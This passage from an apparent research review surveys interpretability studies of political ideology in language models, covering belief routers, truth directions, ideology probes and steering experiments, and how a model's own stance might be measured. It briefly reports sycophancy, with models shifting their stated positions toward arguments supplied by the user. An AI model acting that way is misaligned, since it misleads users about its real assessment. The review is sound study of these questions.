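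A successful swap shows that a subspace can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses it, so Steele and colleagues also removed the routers from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut accuracy on the belief question from 0.956 to 0.000, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on the reality question from 1.000 to 0.022. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or the router for the other position, had almost no effect. Accuracy also collapsed in Qwen2.5-7B, though it started lower, at 0.60 for belief and 0.77 for reality.

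The most important result for anyone designing a political probe is a control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steele and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the activations of the colour words to tell whether each word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. Its accuracy was 1.000 in layers 1–28. Yet the value slot at those same words, which is the part of the activation that controls the colour, had almost the same effect on both questions. Someone with only the probe would conclude that the model separates belief from reality at the colour word. The activations do contain that information, but the value slot doesn't make the distinction. A probe that perfectly separates "the senator says the tax is harmful" from "the tax is harmful" could have the same defect.

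These findings come from models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and from a handful of sentence templates about coloured objects. Replacing colours with materials didn't change the value-slot result, and a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in the one model tested. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models passed the accuracy checks for both questions on only one of five samples of prompts, so the 14-billion-parameter model provides stronger evidence for the Qwen family. Inserting a belief router into a question already about belief should change nothing, but this check failed on Qwen and was uninformative on Mistral.

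### Fiction, hypotheticals and time

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the same team (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) asked whether belief is a special case. They used sentences such as "In the painting, the cup is green", "If things were different, the cup would be green" and "Yesterday the cup was green", training a router on one kind and applying it to the others. Its effect on the other kinds averaged 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the router's effect on its own kind. The team had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for calling the mechanism shared, and Falcon3 fell below it on some runs. Routers trained on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models, so fiction fits the pattern only partly.

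If this holds more widely, "the senator believes" may be one of many phrases, like "in the film" and "last year", that make a model select among the values it has read. An instruction to speak as a character might work similarly, but the researchers didn't test one. The two papers are also in some tension. The transfer results come from models of about 3 billion parameters, but Steele and colleagues concluded from their belief experiments that a 3-billion-parameter model couldn't keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact, even with examples. Larger models might share a router across contexts more or less than these models do.

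Models seem to use new routers for more complicated contexts. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the router for her past belief had no effect on questions about her present belief, while the value slot was largely the same for both. A model might separate a senator's former and current positions in the same way. Models did worse on "X might believe the cup is blue", often giving the cup's actual colour instead of the possible belief.

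Another experiment separates what a model reports from what it uses. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule under which blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. Swapping one subspace always changed the colour the model reported, but never changed who it said should get the object. Swapping a different subspace always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where swapping the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Such a separation could still complicate political tests, because changing the subspace that controls a model's stated view of a carbon tax might not affect how the model grades essays about the tax.

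The paper also casts doubt on simpler kinds of steering. A direction taken from the difference between two average activations changed Qwen's answers no more than random directions of the same size did, while a trained four-dimensional subspace changed them every time. The effect of a single random direction ranged from 2% to 57% between draws, so researchers who use only one as a control could easily mistake noise for an effect.

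### What the model learned in training

Like the story of Noor's pitcher, the ones about Anna's cup and Bob's jar leave out what the model holds true from training.

What a model learned in training can differ from both the text and the character's belief. Suppose that in a story the capital of Australia is Sydney, but Anna thinks it is Melbourne. The model learned in training that it is Canberra. A reality router would presumably select Sydney, because "reality" in the cup experiments means whatever is true according to the prompt.

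Research on truth directions comes closer to this third quantity. A truth direction is a direction along which activations for true and false statements differ, usually for general facts such as "Paris is in France". A prompt that contradicts such a fact should shift the statement's activations along this direction if the direction represents what the prompt supports, but not if it represents what the model learned.

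Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, designed a test for this. One example asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, after the prompt has called the statement that December is in winter there either correct or incorrect. When the prompt denies the statement, a model that accepts the prompt should become less confident in "December", while one that relies on its own knowledge should stay equally confident. No probe can meet both expectations, so the size of each error indicates which one it is closer to.

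Across versions of Llama-2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the probes generally responded to the preceding text. But they also responded to irrelevant text, and the kind of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. So a truth probe's reading can't be assumed to reflect only the model's stored knowledge. Schouten and colleagues add that such a probe may pick up the likely beliefs of a person mentioned in the text, or commonly held beliefs. They left named people out of their data to reduce the first risk, but a political test about senators has to include them.

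Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the direction moves. For each statement, they had a model argue for it and against it, and subtracted the activation for the false side from the activation for the true side. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. If $v_{\text{c}}$ and $v_{\text{nc}}$ are the two resulting vectors, the angle between them is

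$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{\text{c}}\cdot v_{\text{nc}}}{\lVert v_{\text{c}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{nc}}\rVert}\right)$$

An angle of 0° means the passage left the direction unchanged, and 90° means the two directions do not overlap. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle was close to 90° in early layers and dropped sharply toward the middle layers, but it never reached zero.

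Passages that contradicted stored knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. The contradicting passages were also longer, but a control with random words of the same length makes length an unlikely explanation. In Llama's final layer, contradicting passages turned the direction 22° more than random words did, while agreeing passages turned it only 2° more. Contradicting passages also had the larger effect in the other models, but the gap was smaller. This suggests that stored knowledge affects how a model processes new text. It doesn't show which of the two determines the model's answer, because the angle had no consistent relation to changes in the answers. Some passages may also not have contradicted what these models had stored, since the data set was built around the knowledge of larger models.

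One of the data sets came from PolitiFact, which checks politicians' claims. On this data set, the angle rose again in later layers in three of the four models, as it did for contradicting passages. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that the models may still be processing text that conflicts with what they learned. But fact-checkers rule on claims such as whether a carbon tax reduced emissions, so the result concerns how the models handle political facts, not which political positions they endorse.

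A truth direction depends on the model's task, even when the prompt adds no facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions for the two prompts were almost at right angles. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the large change came from adding a question rather than from its wording. One possible reason is that a model that has just been asked a question is about to answer, and a probe can pick up the coming "yes" or "no". A probe trained on bare sentences such as "A carbon tax is harmful" may therefore fail when someone asks the model for its view.

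The choice of layer can even reverse the meaning of a probe's score. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked false negated sentences above true ones almost every time, with an AUC near 0. They worked on both plain and negated sentences only in the middle layers. For the same reason, a political probe trained on "A carbon tax is harmful" would need to be tested on "A carbon tax is not harmful". Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple facts failed on statements that required counting, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. Probes trained on simple political statements may likewise fail on positions that depend on weighing several considerations.

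*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that consistent truth directions emerge in more capable models. However, it cautions that the probes may be measuring something other than truth, and it doesn't test whether the models use these directions.

### Which quantity a political stance resembles

A model's own political stance most resembles what it holds true from training. Suppose a prompt contains a briefing which states that a carbon tax has failed, followed by a speech from a senator who supports the tax anyway:

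| Quantity | The story about Australia | The prompt about a carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed belief | Melbourne, as Anna thinks | The senator supports the tax |
| Stated in the text | Sydney | The tax has failed |
| Held from training | Canberra | The model's position when no one else's view is given |

An own stance can't come from the text, so it has to come from training, including the later training that produces the Assistant.

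The comparison with Canberra is limited because nearly all reliable sources agree on Australia's capital, while a model's training data contains thousands of conflicting opinions about carbon taxes. The model may have learned which speakers tend to hold which opinions without having one of its own.

The router experiments don't test the political case, because both possible answers were already in the prompt and the model only had to select one. The model's own stance on a carbon tax isn't written in the senator's speech, so a lookback to the speech couldn't retrieve it. The model would have to produce it from its weights while the senator's view was available a few lines earlier. Adarsh and colleagues cite earlier work on facts, which found that some attention heads draw on stored knowledge while others copy from the context, and that the two compete in later layers. Neither the belief experiments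 nor the truth probes have tested whether a model's own stance competes with a speaker's in a similar way.

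## What existing probes of political ideology measure

In the painted-cup experiments, researchers wrote the stories, so they could make a character's belief differ from the facts. Studies of political ideology have mostly used labels that came with the data, such as a lawmaker's voting record, the party of a tweet's author or the slant of a text. Several of these studies describe their results as the model's own opinions, but none of the labels records what the model would answer.

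### Probes trained on lawmakers' names

Kim and colleagues asked three 7-billion-parameter chat models (Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna) to generate a statement by a named US politician, and supplied the start of the reply, "In 2019, [politician's name] said that". They recorded the activation of every attention head at that point, before the model had written anything of its own. They did this for the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress, 552 politicians in total.

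The label was the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. It runs from −1 for the most liberal record to 1 for the most conservative. Because the score is a number and not a category, Kim and colleagues fitted each probe by ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - \theta\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the politician's score, $x_i$ the head's activation and $\theta$ the probe's weights. The second term keeps the weights small, which reduces overfitting.

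The probes were tested on politicians left out of the training data, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a probe puts everyone in the right order and about 0 when the order is random. The best attention head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the 32 best heads raised these scores to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. With shuffled labels, the best heads reached about 0.15.

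These correlations are less impressive than they look, because Congress has two parties that hardly overlap. Suppose the parties are the same size and every Republican scores to the right of every Democrat. A list that gives only each member's party then has a rank correlation of $\sqrt{3/4}\approx 0.87$ with the true scores. A probe gives every member a slightly different score, so one that knew only the party and ordered members randomly within it would do worse, at 0.75. If a probe sorts the parties perfectly and has a rank correlation of $r$ within each party, the overall correlation is

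$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

For Llama-2's best head, this gives an $r$ of about 0.42. The head probably carries some information about who is more conservative within a party, but most of its score could come from separating Republicans from Democrats.

A probe may score well even when the model is not preparing a political statement. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, and the best heads scored 0.83–0.88. When Nourji instead asked the models to reverse the letters of the politician's name, the best heads still scored 0.771, 0.682 and 0.692, close to what a probe given only the party would score. The name alone seems to be enough to roughly recover the politician's party, and the political prompt seems to add some detail. Names also hint at gender and ethnic background, which correlate with party in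 Congress, so part of the score may not require the model to recognise the politician.

The 552 prompts differ only in the politician, so the model's own position on a carbon tax should be the same in all of them. A probe that places Elizabeth Warren to the left of Rand Paul must be using something that differs between the two politicians rather than the model's own position.

The same probes worked for other kinds of speaker. Kim and colleagues replaced the politician with one of 400 news outlets, in a prompt ending "reported that", and compared the probes' readings with slant ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. For 411 political parties from around the world, the correlation for Llama-2 was 0.531. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia but was negative in some other countries.

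Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament, and the best heads scored only 0.415–0.667. But the heads that did best on Europeans were mostly the ones that did best on Americans, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.85–0.92 across all heads. Models seem to use some of the same components to track the ideology of many kinds of speaker. Every prompt named a speaker, though, so this overlap isn't evidence about the model's own views.

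Kim and colleagues also applied their probes, word by word, to essays that the models wrote without an assigned perspective. They describe the readings as showing the ideological stances "implicitly adopted" by a model, but one of their examples suggests that a reading can instead reflect a belief the model attributes to others. In an essay on abortion, the probe gave a conservative reading to Mistral's words about "the intentional termination of a human life". Mistral had introduced those words with "pro-life advocates argue that", and it ended the essay by calling the right to choose a fundamental human right. This is a single example, and Kim and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation to future work.

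The average reading over a whole essay is harder to interpret. It was slightly conservative for all three models (0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna). But when the same models completed sentences beginning "I believe that" on the same nine issues, GPT-4o rated the results as slightly liberal. These findings may not conflict, because the prompts were different. However, Kim and colleagues fitted the probes to activations at the end of a politician's introduction, and there's no reason why 0 should also mean "neutral" in the middle of an essay, so comparing two passages of the same essay is safer than relying on the average.

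### Probes trained on political texts

Tam used politicians' writing instead of their names. The data were 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labeled with its author's party. Tam recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the last token of each tweet. Probes did little better than chance in the first layers and passed an AUC of 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18, which Tam chose for steering, the AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 with cross-validation. When Tam simply asked the model instead, its accuracy was 64.4%.

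Tam's experiment used tweets by politicians and had no user, though Tam presents the direction as the model's representation of its user's politics. A tweet's party label can correlate with its topic as well as its author. Tam split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and examined the ten most important to the classification. Five had a recognisable political theme. One responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights, and its top 30 were all Democratic. These features look like talking points, so the probe may depend more on what a tweet is about than on who wrote it.

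The probe might also recognise individual authors. If the same senator's tweets appear in both the training and test data, a probe can gain accuracy by learning her style. Tam reports five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each member's tweets in one fold.

A simpler direction, the average Republican activation minus the average Democratic one, had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension, but the gap has another possible cause. If the two groups' activations are normally distributed around averages $\mu_R$ and $\mu_D$ with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best single direction for telling them apart is

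$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_R - \mu_D)$$

The direction a trained probe learns can differ greatly from the difference in averages, $\mu_R-\mu_D$, when activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to party. The probe would then outperform the difference in averages even if a single direction held all the partisan information.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, object to using a single left-right axis because someone can be left-wing on the economy and right-wing on immigration. They used four axes: equality versus markets, global versus national interests, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about them. They labelled each statement with the lean they had asked GPT-4o for.

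The researchers probed eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters at the last token of each statement. The best accuracy, averaged over the four axes, ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across models. On statements from an online political quiz and a media-bias questionnaire, Llama3-8B's separate probes for each axis stayed accurate, while a probe trained on a single left-right axis got worse. Directions for seemingly unrelated positions can also be similar. In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, one of their methods gave directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) with a similarity of 0.85, which fell to −0.17 by layer 28.

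Hu and colleagues' method can't literally be detecting the model's "internal stance", although they describe it that way. The data contain opposing statements on the same issues, and the probes mostly classify one side as left and the other as right. If the probes measured the model's own position on taxing the rich, they would give the same result for statements supporting and opposing it.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because the model might represent whether it *agrees* with each statement. Let $t$ be 1 if a statement leans left, let $s$ be 1 if the model favours the left-wing position on that issue, and let $a$ be 1 if the model agrees with the statement. Then

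$$a = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad t = s.$$

If the model takes the left-wing side of every issue, $s$ is always 1 and $a$ always equals $t$. A probe with perfect accuracy could then have learned either "this statement leans left" or "the model agrees". This is a realistic worry because chat models tend to give left-leaning answers. The same problem applies to the lawmakers. If a model approves of liberal politicians, its approval signal might rank Warren and Paul in the same order as their votes do.

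Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with a public collection of political texts, 1,280 labeled liberal and 1,280 labeled conservative. The probe on the best attention head, in layer 30, was 90% accurate. Here too the labels describe the texts, and the probe could be detecting the model's agreement with a text rather than the text's ideology. The study's results from steering the model are more informative.

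### Does steering change the speaker or the stance?

Steering a model along a political direction changes what it writes, and this has two possible explanations. The direction might determine who is speaking, so the model continues the text as a liberal or a conservative would. Or the direction might change the position the model takes when it speaks as itself.

Kim and colleagues steered their three models as they completed "I believe that" on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change. Over 1,134 statements, they varied the strength and direction of the push and the number of heads. GPT-4o rated the slant of each result, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between the push and the slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. (The rating prompt in the appendix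 has "strongly conservative" at the low end, but the results treat low ratings as liberal, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.)

Steering worked only in the earlier layers. In Llama-2, the correlation was 0.540 when Kim and colleagues intervened in layers 1–21 and −0.022 when they intervened from layer 22 onward. Yet a head in layer 26 predicted lawmakers' scores at 0.840, almost as well as the best head in the model. This is another case where a probe can read a property from a place where changing it has little effect.

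Tam's results fit the first explanation best. Tam steered Llama as it completed 150 unfinished sentences, and some completions did switch political sides. Llama completed "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" with benefits for workers when steered left and costs for families when steered right. It also cited the Economic Policy Institute when steered left and the libertarian Cato Institute when steered right. Across the prompts, it invented quotations from real people whose politics matched the steering, like the one from Mo Brooks on Medicare for All.

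In at least one of Tam's examples, the speaker's political side did not match the position expressed. Adding justices to the Supreme Court is associated with the left. When Tam pushed the model left on "Packing the Supreme Court would be", it produced an invented quotation from Barack Obama opposing the idea. When pushed right, it called the idea "a power grab by Trump" and then argued that a larger court would be constitutional. On repealing Obamacare, both pushes led to arguments against repeal, which the model attributed to a Democratic senator in one case and to medical charities in the other. Pushing along a direction for the model's own stance should have changed the position in these cases, but the leftward push produced a Democratic speaker more reliably than it changed the position.

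One of Kim's tests had a similar result. The researchers gave Llama-2 a summary of a 2024 law promoting nuclear energy, too recent to be in its training data. The model supported the law whether they steered it left or right, but its reasons changed. It wrote about emissions and marginalised communities when steered left, and about dependence on Russia and China when steered right. Both sides may simply like this law, but the result shows that a model's measured slant can shift without its stance changing.

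The second explanation needs evidence from prompts that ask for the model's own view, which Tam's unfinished sentences don't do. Gurgurov and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. They asked for Llama's opinion in 11 wordings and assigned no persona. They then steered 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total, along the difference between the average conservative and average liberal activations.

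English answers moved as intended for all 11 wordings, and reversing the push moved them the other way. The same directions, taken from English texts, also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, although the number of unusable answers sometimes rose sharply. In Turkish, a push toward the liberal side raised the number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8, more than half of the test.

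These are the only results that show a direction learned from political labels changing something close to the model's own stance on a standard questionnaire, though the questionnaire has problems that the next section discusses. They don't show that the direction represents that stance, because "Agree" looks the same whether it comes from the Assistant or from a conservative that the Assistant is now imitating. Gurgurov and colleagues also used a very large push, which in the main experiment was 25 standard deviations of each head's normal activity along the direction. Llama would almost never reach such values by itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it normally arrives at its answers.

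The experiments in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) come closest to a test for which the two explanations predict different results. Zhang learned directions from lawmakers' names in the same way as Kim and colleagues, for Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, and asked each model during steering whether 240 short policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering to the right should make the model label more statements liberal if it moves the viewpoint from which the model judges, but more statements conservative if the direction represents the lean of the text.

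The effect of steering differed between models. Llama-2 labeled more statements liberal when steered to the right, however many heads Zhang steered, and Qwen did so in four of five settings. Llama-3.1 did the opposite in four of five settings. Each correlation is based on only seven averages, one per steering strength, so its direction is more informative than its size. The direction should also be read with care, because the numerical coding printed in the paper would reverse the sign of every correlation, but Zhang's description of Llama-2's individual labels matches the account given here.

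So the same method may find different things in different models. The lawmaker direction seems to track the text's political lean in Llama-3.1, which Tam and Gurgurov also used, but seems to express a viewpoint in Llama-2. That viewpoint could still belong to a speaker the model is imitating, since conservatives call things "liberal" more readily than liberals do.

The directions worked less well for predicting votes. Zhang asked the models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". The liberal voter chose Biden almost regardless of steering. For the conservative voter, steering changed Llama-3.1's answers as expected, changed Llama-2's in the opposite way and barely affected Qwen's. The prompt states the voter's politics, so if the direction represented a person's ideology in general, steering along it should have changed the predicted vote as expected.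 In Llama-2 and Qwen, the direction probably doesn't represent ideology that generally. Zhang suggests that voting depends on partly separate representations, and that later training may have made the models less responsive to steering on elections.

Steering also made Llama-2 worse at removing bias from text. Zhang asked it to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally, and GPT-5 judged the results. Steering left made the rewrites more liberal, in one case adding a phrase about "systemic oppression", and steering right made them more conservative and sometimes incoherent. This fits either explanation, because a partisan speaker and a model with partisan views would both have a slanted idea of what is neutral.

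Hu and colleagues conclude from some of their steering results that models' answers don't always reflect their internal intentions. They asked a model about taxing the rich and, at each layer, converted the activations into the words the model would say next if it stopped there. After they steered the model to the right, the middle layers favoured "negative", but the last two layers switched to "subject", as in "this is a subjective question". But the steering had put the negative opinion there. Without steering, the model leaned toward "positive", which is better evidence of its own view, though it's only one question.

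Refusals also complicate measurement. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B toward conservative answers on 126 political statements. As the steering got stronger, Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers, while Llama mostly refused more often. Using public sparse autoencoders, Kabir and colleagues found 18,458 features active in Gemma on these statements and 4,412 in Llama. They conclude that Llama refuses partly because it lacks the political features it would need to answer, and report that Gemma also refused more often after they deleted a small set of its political features.

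This conclusion doesn't fit well with the results from Gurgurov and colleagues, who steered the same Llama model to conservative answers in English without a single unusable reply. The results may differ because Kabir and colleagues intervened at one layer and Gurgurov and colleagues at 256 heads. The feature counts are also hard to compare, because the number of active features depends on how each autoencoder was trained, and Llama's was trained on the base model, not the chat version.

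On balance, the evidence favours the first explanation for Tam's direction, which selected a political camp even when the position didn't follow. It's too early to say for the other directions. Imitating a conservative usually means giving conservative opinions, so the first explanation can account for almost any change in stance and is hard to rule out by steering alone.

### No study has used both labels

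The table lists what each study measured. "Heads" means that the researchers probed or steered attention heads.

| Study | Models | What the model processed | Source of the label | Activations | Score | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2, Mistral, Vicuna (7B) | Politician's name, in a request for a statement | Politician's votes | Heads, last token of the prompt | Correlation 0.85–0.86 | Slant of statements shifts |
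| Nourji | Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B | The same, or the name in a letter-reversal task | Politician's votes | Heads, last token of the prompt | Correlation 0.83–0.88; letter reversal 0.68–0.77 | Not tested |
| Zhang | Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B | Politician's name | Politician's votes | Heads | – | Changes bias labels; weak or mixed effect on votes |
| Tam | Llama 3.1 8B | Tweets by members of Congress | Author's party | Residual stream, layer 18, last token | AUC 0.945 | Some positions reverse; invented quotations |
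| Hu and colleagues | Eight models (1–8B) | Statements by GPT-4o | Lean requested from GPT-4o | Every layer, last token | Accuracy 0.92–0.96 | Slant of answers shifts |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | Liberal and conservative texts | Lean of the text | Heads | Accuracy 0.90 | Political Compass answers shift |
| Kabir and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B | Political statements | Liberal and conservative answers in a data set | Layer 14 (Llama), layer 20 (Gemma) | Feature counts | Gemma turns conservative; Llama refuses more |

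None of the seven studies labels the same activations with both a speaker's ideology and the model's own stance, and no other published study seems to either. So there doesn't yet appear to be a direct test of whether a model represents the two separately.

Two of the teams already had much of what they needed to distinguish a model's own stance from its tracking of other people's ideology. Gurgurov and colleagues had probes for Llama and its own answers to 62 statements, but they used the answers only to measure the effect of steering. They could have checked whether the probes predicted those answers without steering. Kabir and colleagues recorded how each model answered the same 126 statements with no persona, as a liberal, and as a conservative. Those answers could provide separate labels for the model's own stance and the persona's, but the researchers didn't train a probe on either.

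Adding a label for the model's agreement to existing data would not be enough if it nearly always matched the label for the author's ideology. In the congressional tweets, for example, a model that sided with Democrats on everything would agree with most Democratic tweets and disagree with most Republican ones, so probes for the author's party and the model's agreement would be trained on nearly the same labels. A useful test needs many cases in which the model agrees with a conservative or disagrees with a liberal, and finding them requires first measuring the model's own positions.

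## How to define and measure a model's own political stance

A researcher has to know a model's position before looking for claims on which it disagrees with a speaker. No story supplies an oracle label for the model's own stance, so the researcher has to derive the label from the model's behavior.

A researcher could measure a model's own political stance from several kinds of behaviour. She could take its answer to a plain political question, or accept only answers that stay the same when the question is reworded. She could also look for positions that the model defends when challenged, or that affect its other work, such as judging arguments. Or she could ask the model about its own politics.

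### The default answer

The natural starting point is to ask the model a plain question with no persona, because the answer is close to what an ordinary user would get. But many published measurements assign a role. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills and placed them on the same scale as 1,327 members of Congress. On the main partisan axis, the models' positions spanned nearly the whole gap between the two parties.

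The prompt began "Pretend that you are a member of the United States House of Representatives" and named no party or district. The votes are therefore evidence about the persona each model adopts when playing an unspecified legislator. Aldahoul and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their estimates "role-conditioned".

The role a model is given seems to matter a good deal. When the same researchers asked the models to answer a national survey as a US voter, every model's answers fell on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern. The questions also differed, so the role may not be the only cause. But judging by the survey, treating the legislator scores as each model's own stance would put these two models at the wrong ends of the list.

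For the survey, Aldahoul and colleagues also tried dropping the instruction to pretend. They compared the two sets of answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the answers match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. Kappa averaged about 0.7. If "support" and "oppose" are equally common, $p_e$ is 0.5 and a kappa of 0.7 means that 85% of answers match, so the answers to roughly 14 of the 92 survey items changed. When prompted to answer "as an LLM", several models refused to take positions, and kappa was above 0.6 for those that still answered most items.

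The researchers conclude that their estimates aren't artifacts of the role-play wording. That is reasonable for a model's average position, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. But a probe trains on individual items, so one wrong label in seven would be a serious problem. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't expose these errors, because the models gave nearly identical answers each time at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely answer.

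### Answers that survive rewording

A stricter label would require the model to give the same answer to different versions of the question. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, such as the war in Ukraine and the status of Tibet. They asked each question in three wordings with no persona. They then added arguments, reversed the question, or translated it.

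In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models answer as particular survey participants from Chile, France and Brazil, choosing between pairs of policy proposals. They then tested the effect of swapping the order of the two proposals. In another test, they labelled the ends of the numeric left-right scale that the prompt used to describe each participant's politics.

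| Change to the prompt | Who answered | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you are a U.S. voter" removed | 33 models | About 15% of answers changed (from kappa) | Aldahoul and colleagues |
| Three wordings | 9 models, no persona | At least one opposite answer in 42 of 216 cases | Alali and colleagues |
| Arguments, reversed questions and translations added | The same 9 models | Stance changed in 98 of 216 cases | Alali and colleagues |
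| Two proposals swapped | 3 models as simulated citizens | 12–31% of choices changed | Fuentes-Jofre and Candia |
| Ends of the left-right scale labelled | Qwen3-32B as simulated citizens | 21–28% of choices changed | Fuentes-Jofre and Candia |

The 42 cases (a count from the published results) include eight of the nine models on Kashmir. Seven of the eight sided with India by majority vote over the three wordings, but each also gave the opposite answer at least once. A summary of the majority votes would show near-unanimity and leave out this variation. Some of the variation is sampling noise, because Alali and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.9, where answers vary between runs.

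The 98 cases probably overstate how often a stance changed. One pair of reversed questions asks whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs. A model could answer yes to both without changing its position. A reversed question is a fair test only if it exactly negates the original.

The results for simulated citizens show how much a small change in format can affect a model's answers, although they don't measure its default stance. Before the researchers labelled the scale, left-right differences over proposals among simulated Chileans tended to run in the opposite direction from those among real Chileans, with a correlation of −0.44. When they added the words "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to 0.41. A questionnaire that asked a model to place itself on an unlabelled scale could go wrong in the same way.

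Other studies found more stability. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), paraphrasing sometimes changed smaller models' votes on a motion but rarely changed larger models', and the overall political pattern stayed the same. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found very small differences between five languages, but Alali and colleagues found that models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. The disputes Alali and colleagues studied are often between countries with different languages, which may explain the contrast. A label measured in English should be applied only to the model's behaviour in English.

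### Positions under challenge and in other tasks

Resistance to opposing arguments is better treated as a separate measure of how firm a stance is, taken after the researcher has labeled the stance. Holding a position against an opposing argument can look like conviction, but the model may have learned a fixed response. If it gives way, it may do so because the argument is good or because it defers to whoever supplied it. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) describes shifts toward a supplied argument as sycophancy. An opposing argument also puts someone else's view into the prompt, which the definition of own stance excludes.

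The position that shapes a model's work on other tasks is a better candidate for its own stance, since a stance that affected only questionnaire answers would hardly matter. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had nine models react to 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. The models answered multiple-choice questions about each post, wrote a reply to the politician, and wrote a comment to publish alongside the post.

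Free text has to be classified by a judge model, which introduces errors. In a check by human annotators, the judge classified 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments correctly. Each prompt also had the tested model identify the stance of the politician who wrote the post before giving its own, so its answer could be partly a reaction to the politician.

Different tasks may also give different results. In experiments by Steele and colleagues, the colours that a model reported didn't match the way it sorted objects. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with a model, and detected no effect on the voters' attitudes when the model wasn't instructed to argue for a side. The models' positions may still have been present in the conversations without persuading people, but we can't assume that a lean measured by survey has much effect elsewhere.

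Other tasks are most useful for checking a label that comes from direct questions. For example, the researcher could give the model two equally good arguments, one for a carbon tax and one against, ask which is stronger, and then ask again with the order swapped. If the model supports the tax in the questionnaire but consistently prefers the argument against it, the researcher should re-examine the questionnaire item.

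### What a model reports about itself

Asking a model "Do you believe in a carbon tax?" measures its own stance only if its answer depends on a state of its own. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that it does in *Assertion and Belief*. They tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but sound absurd when someone asserts them. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out this puzzle in 1942.

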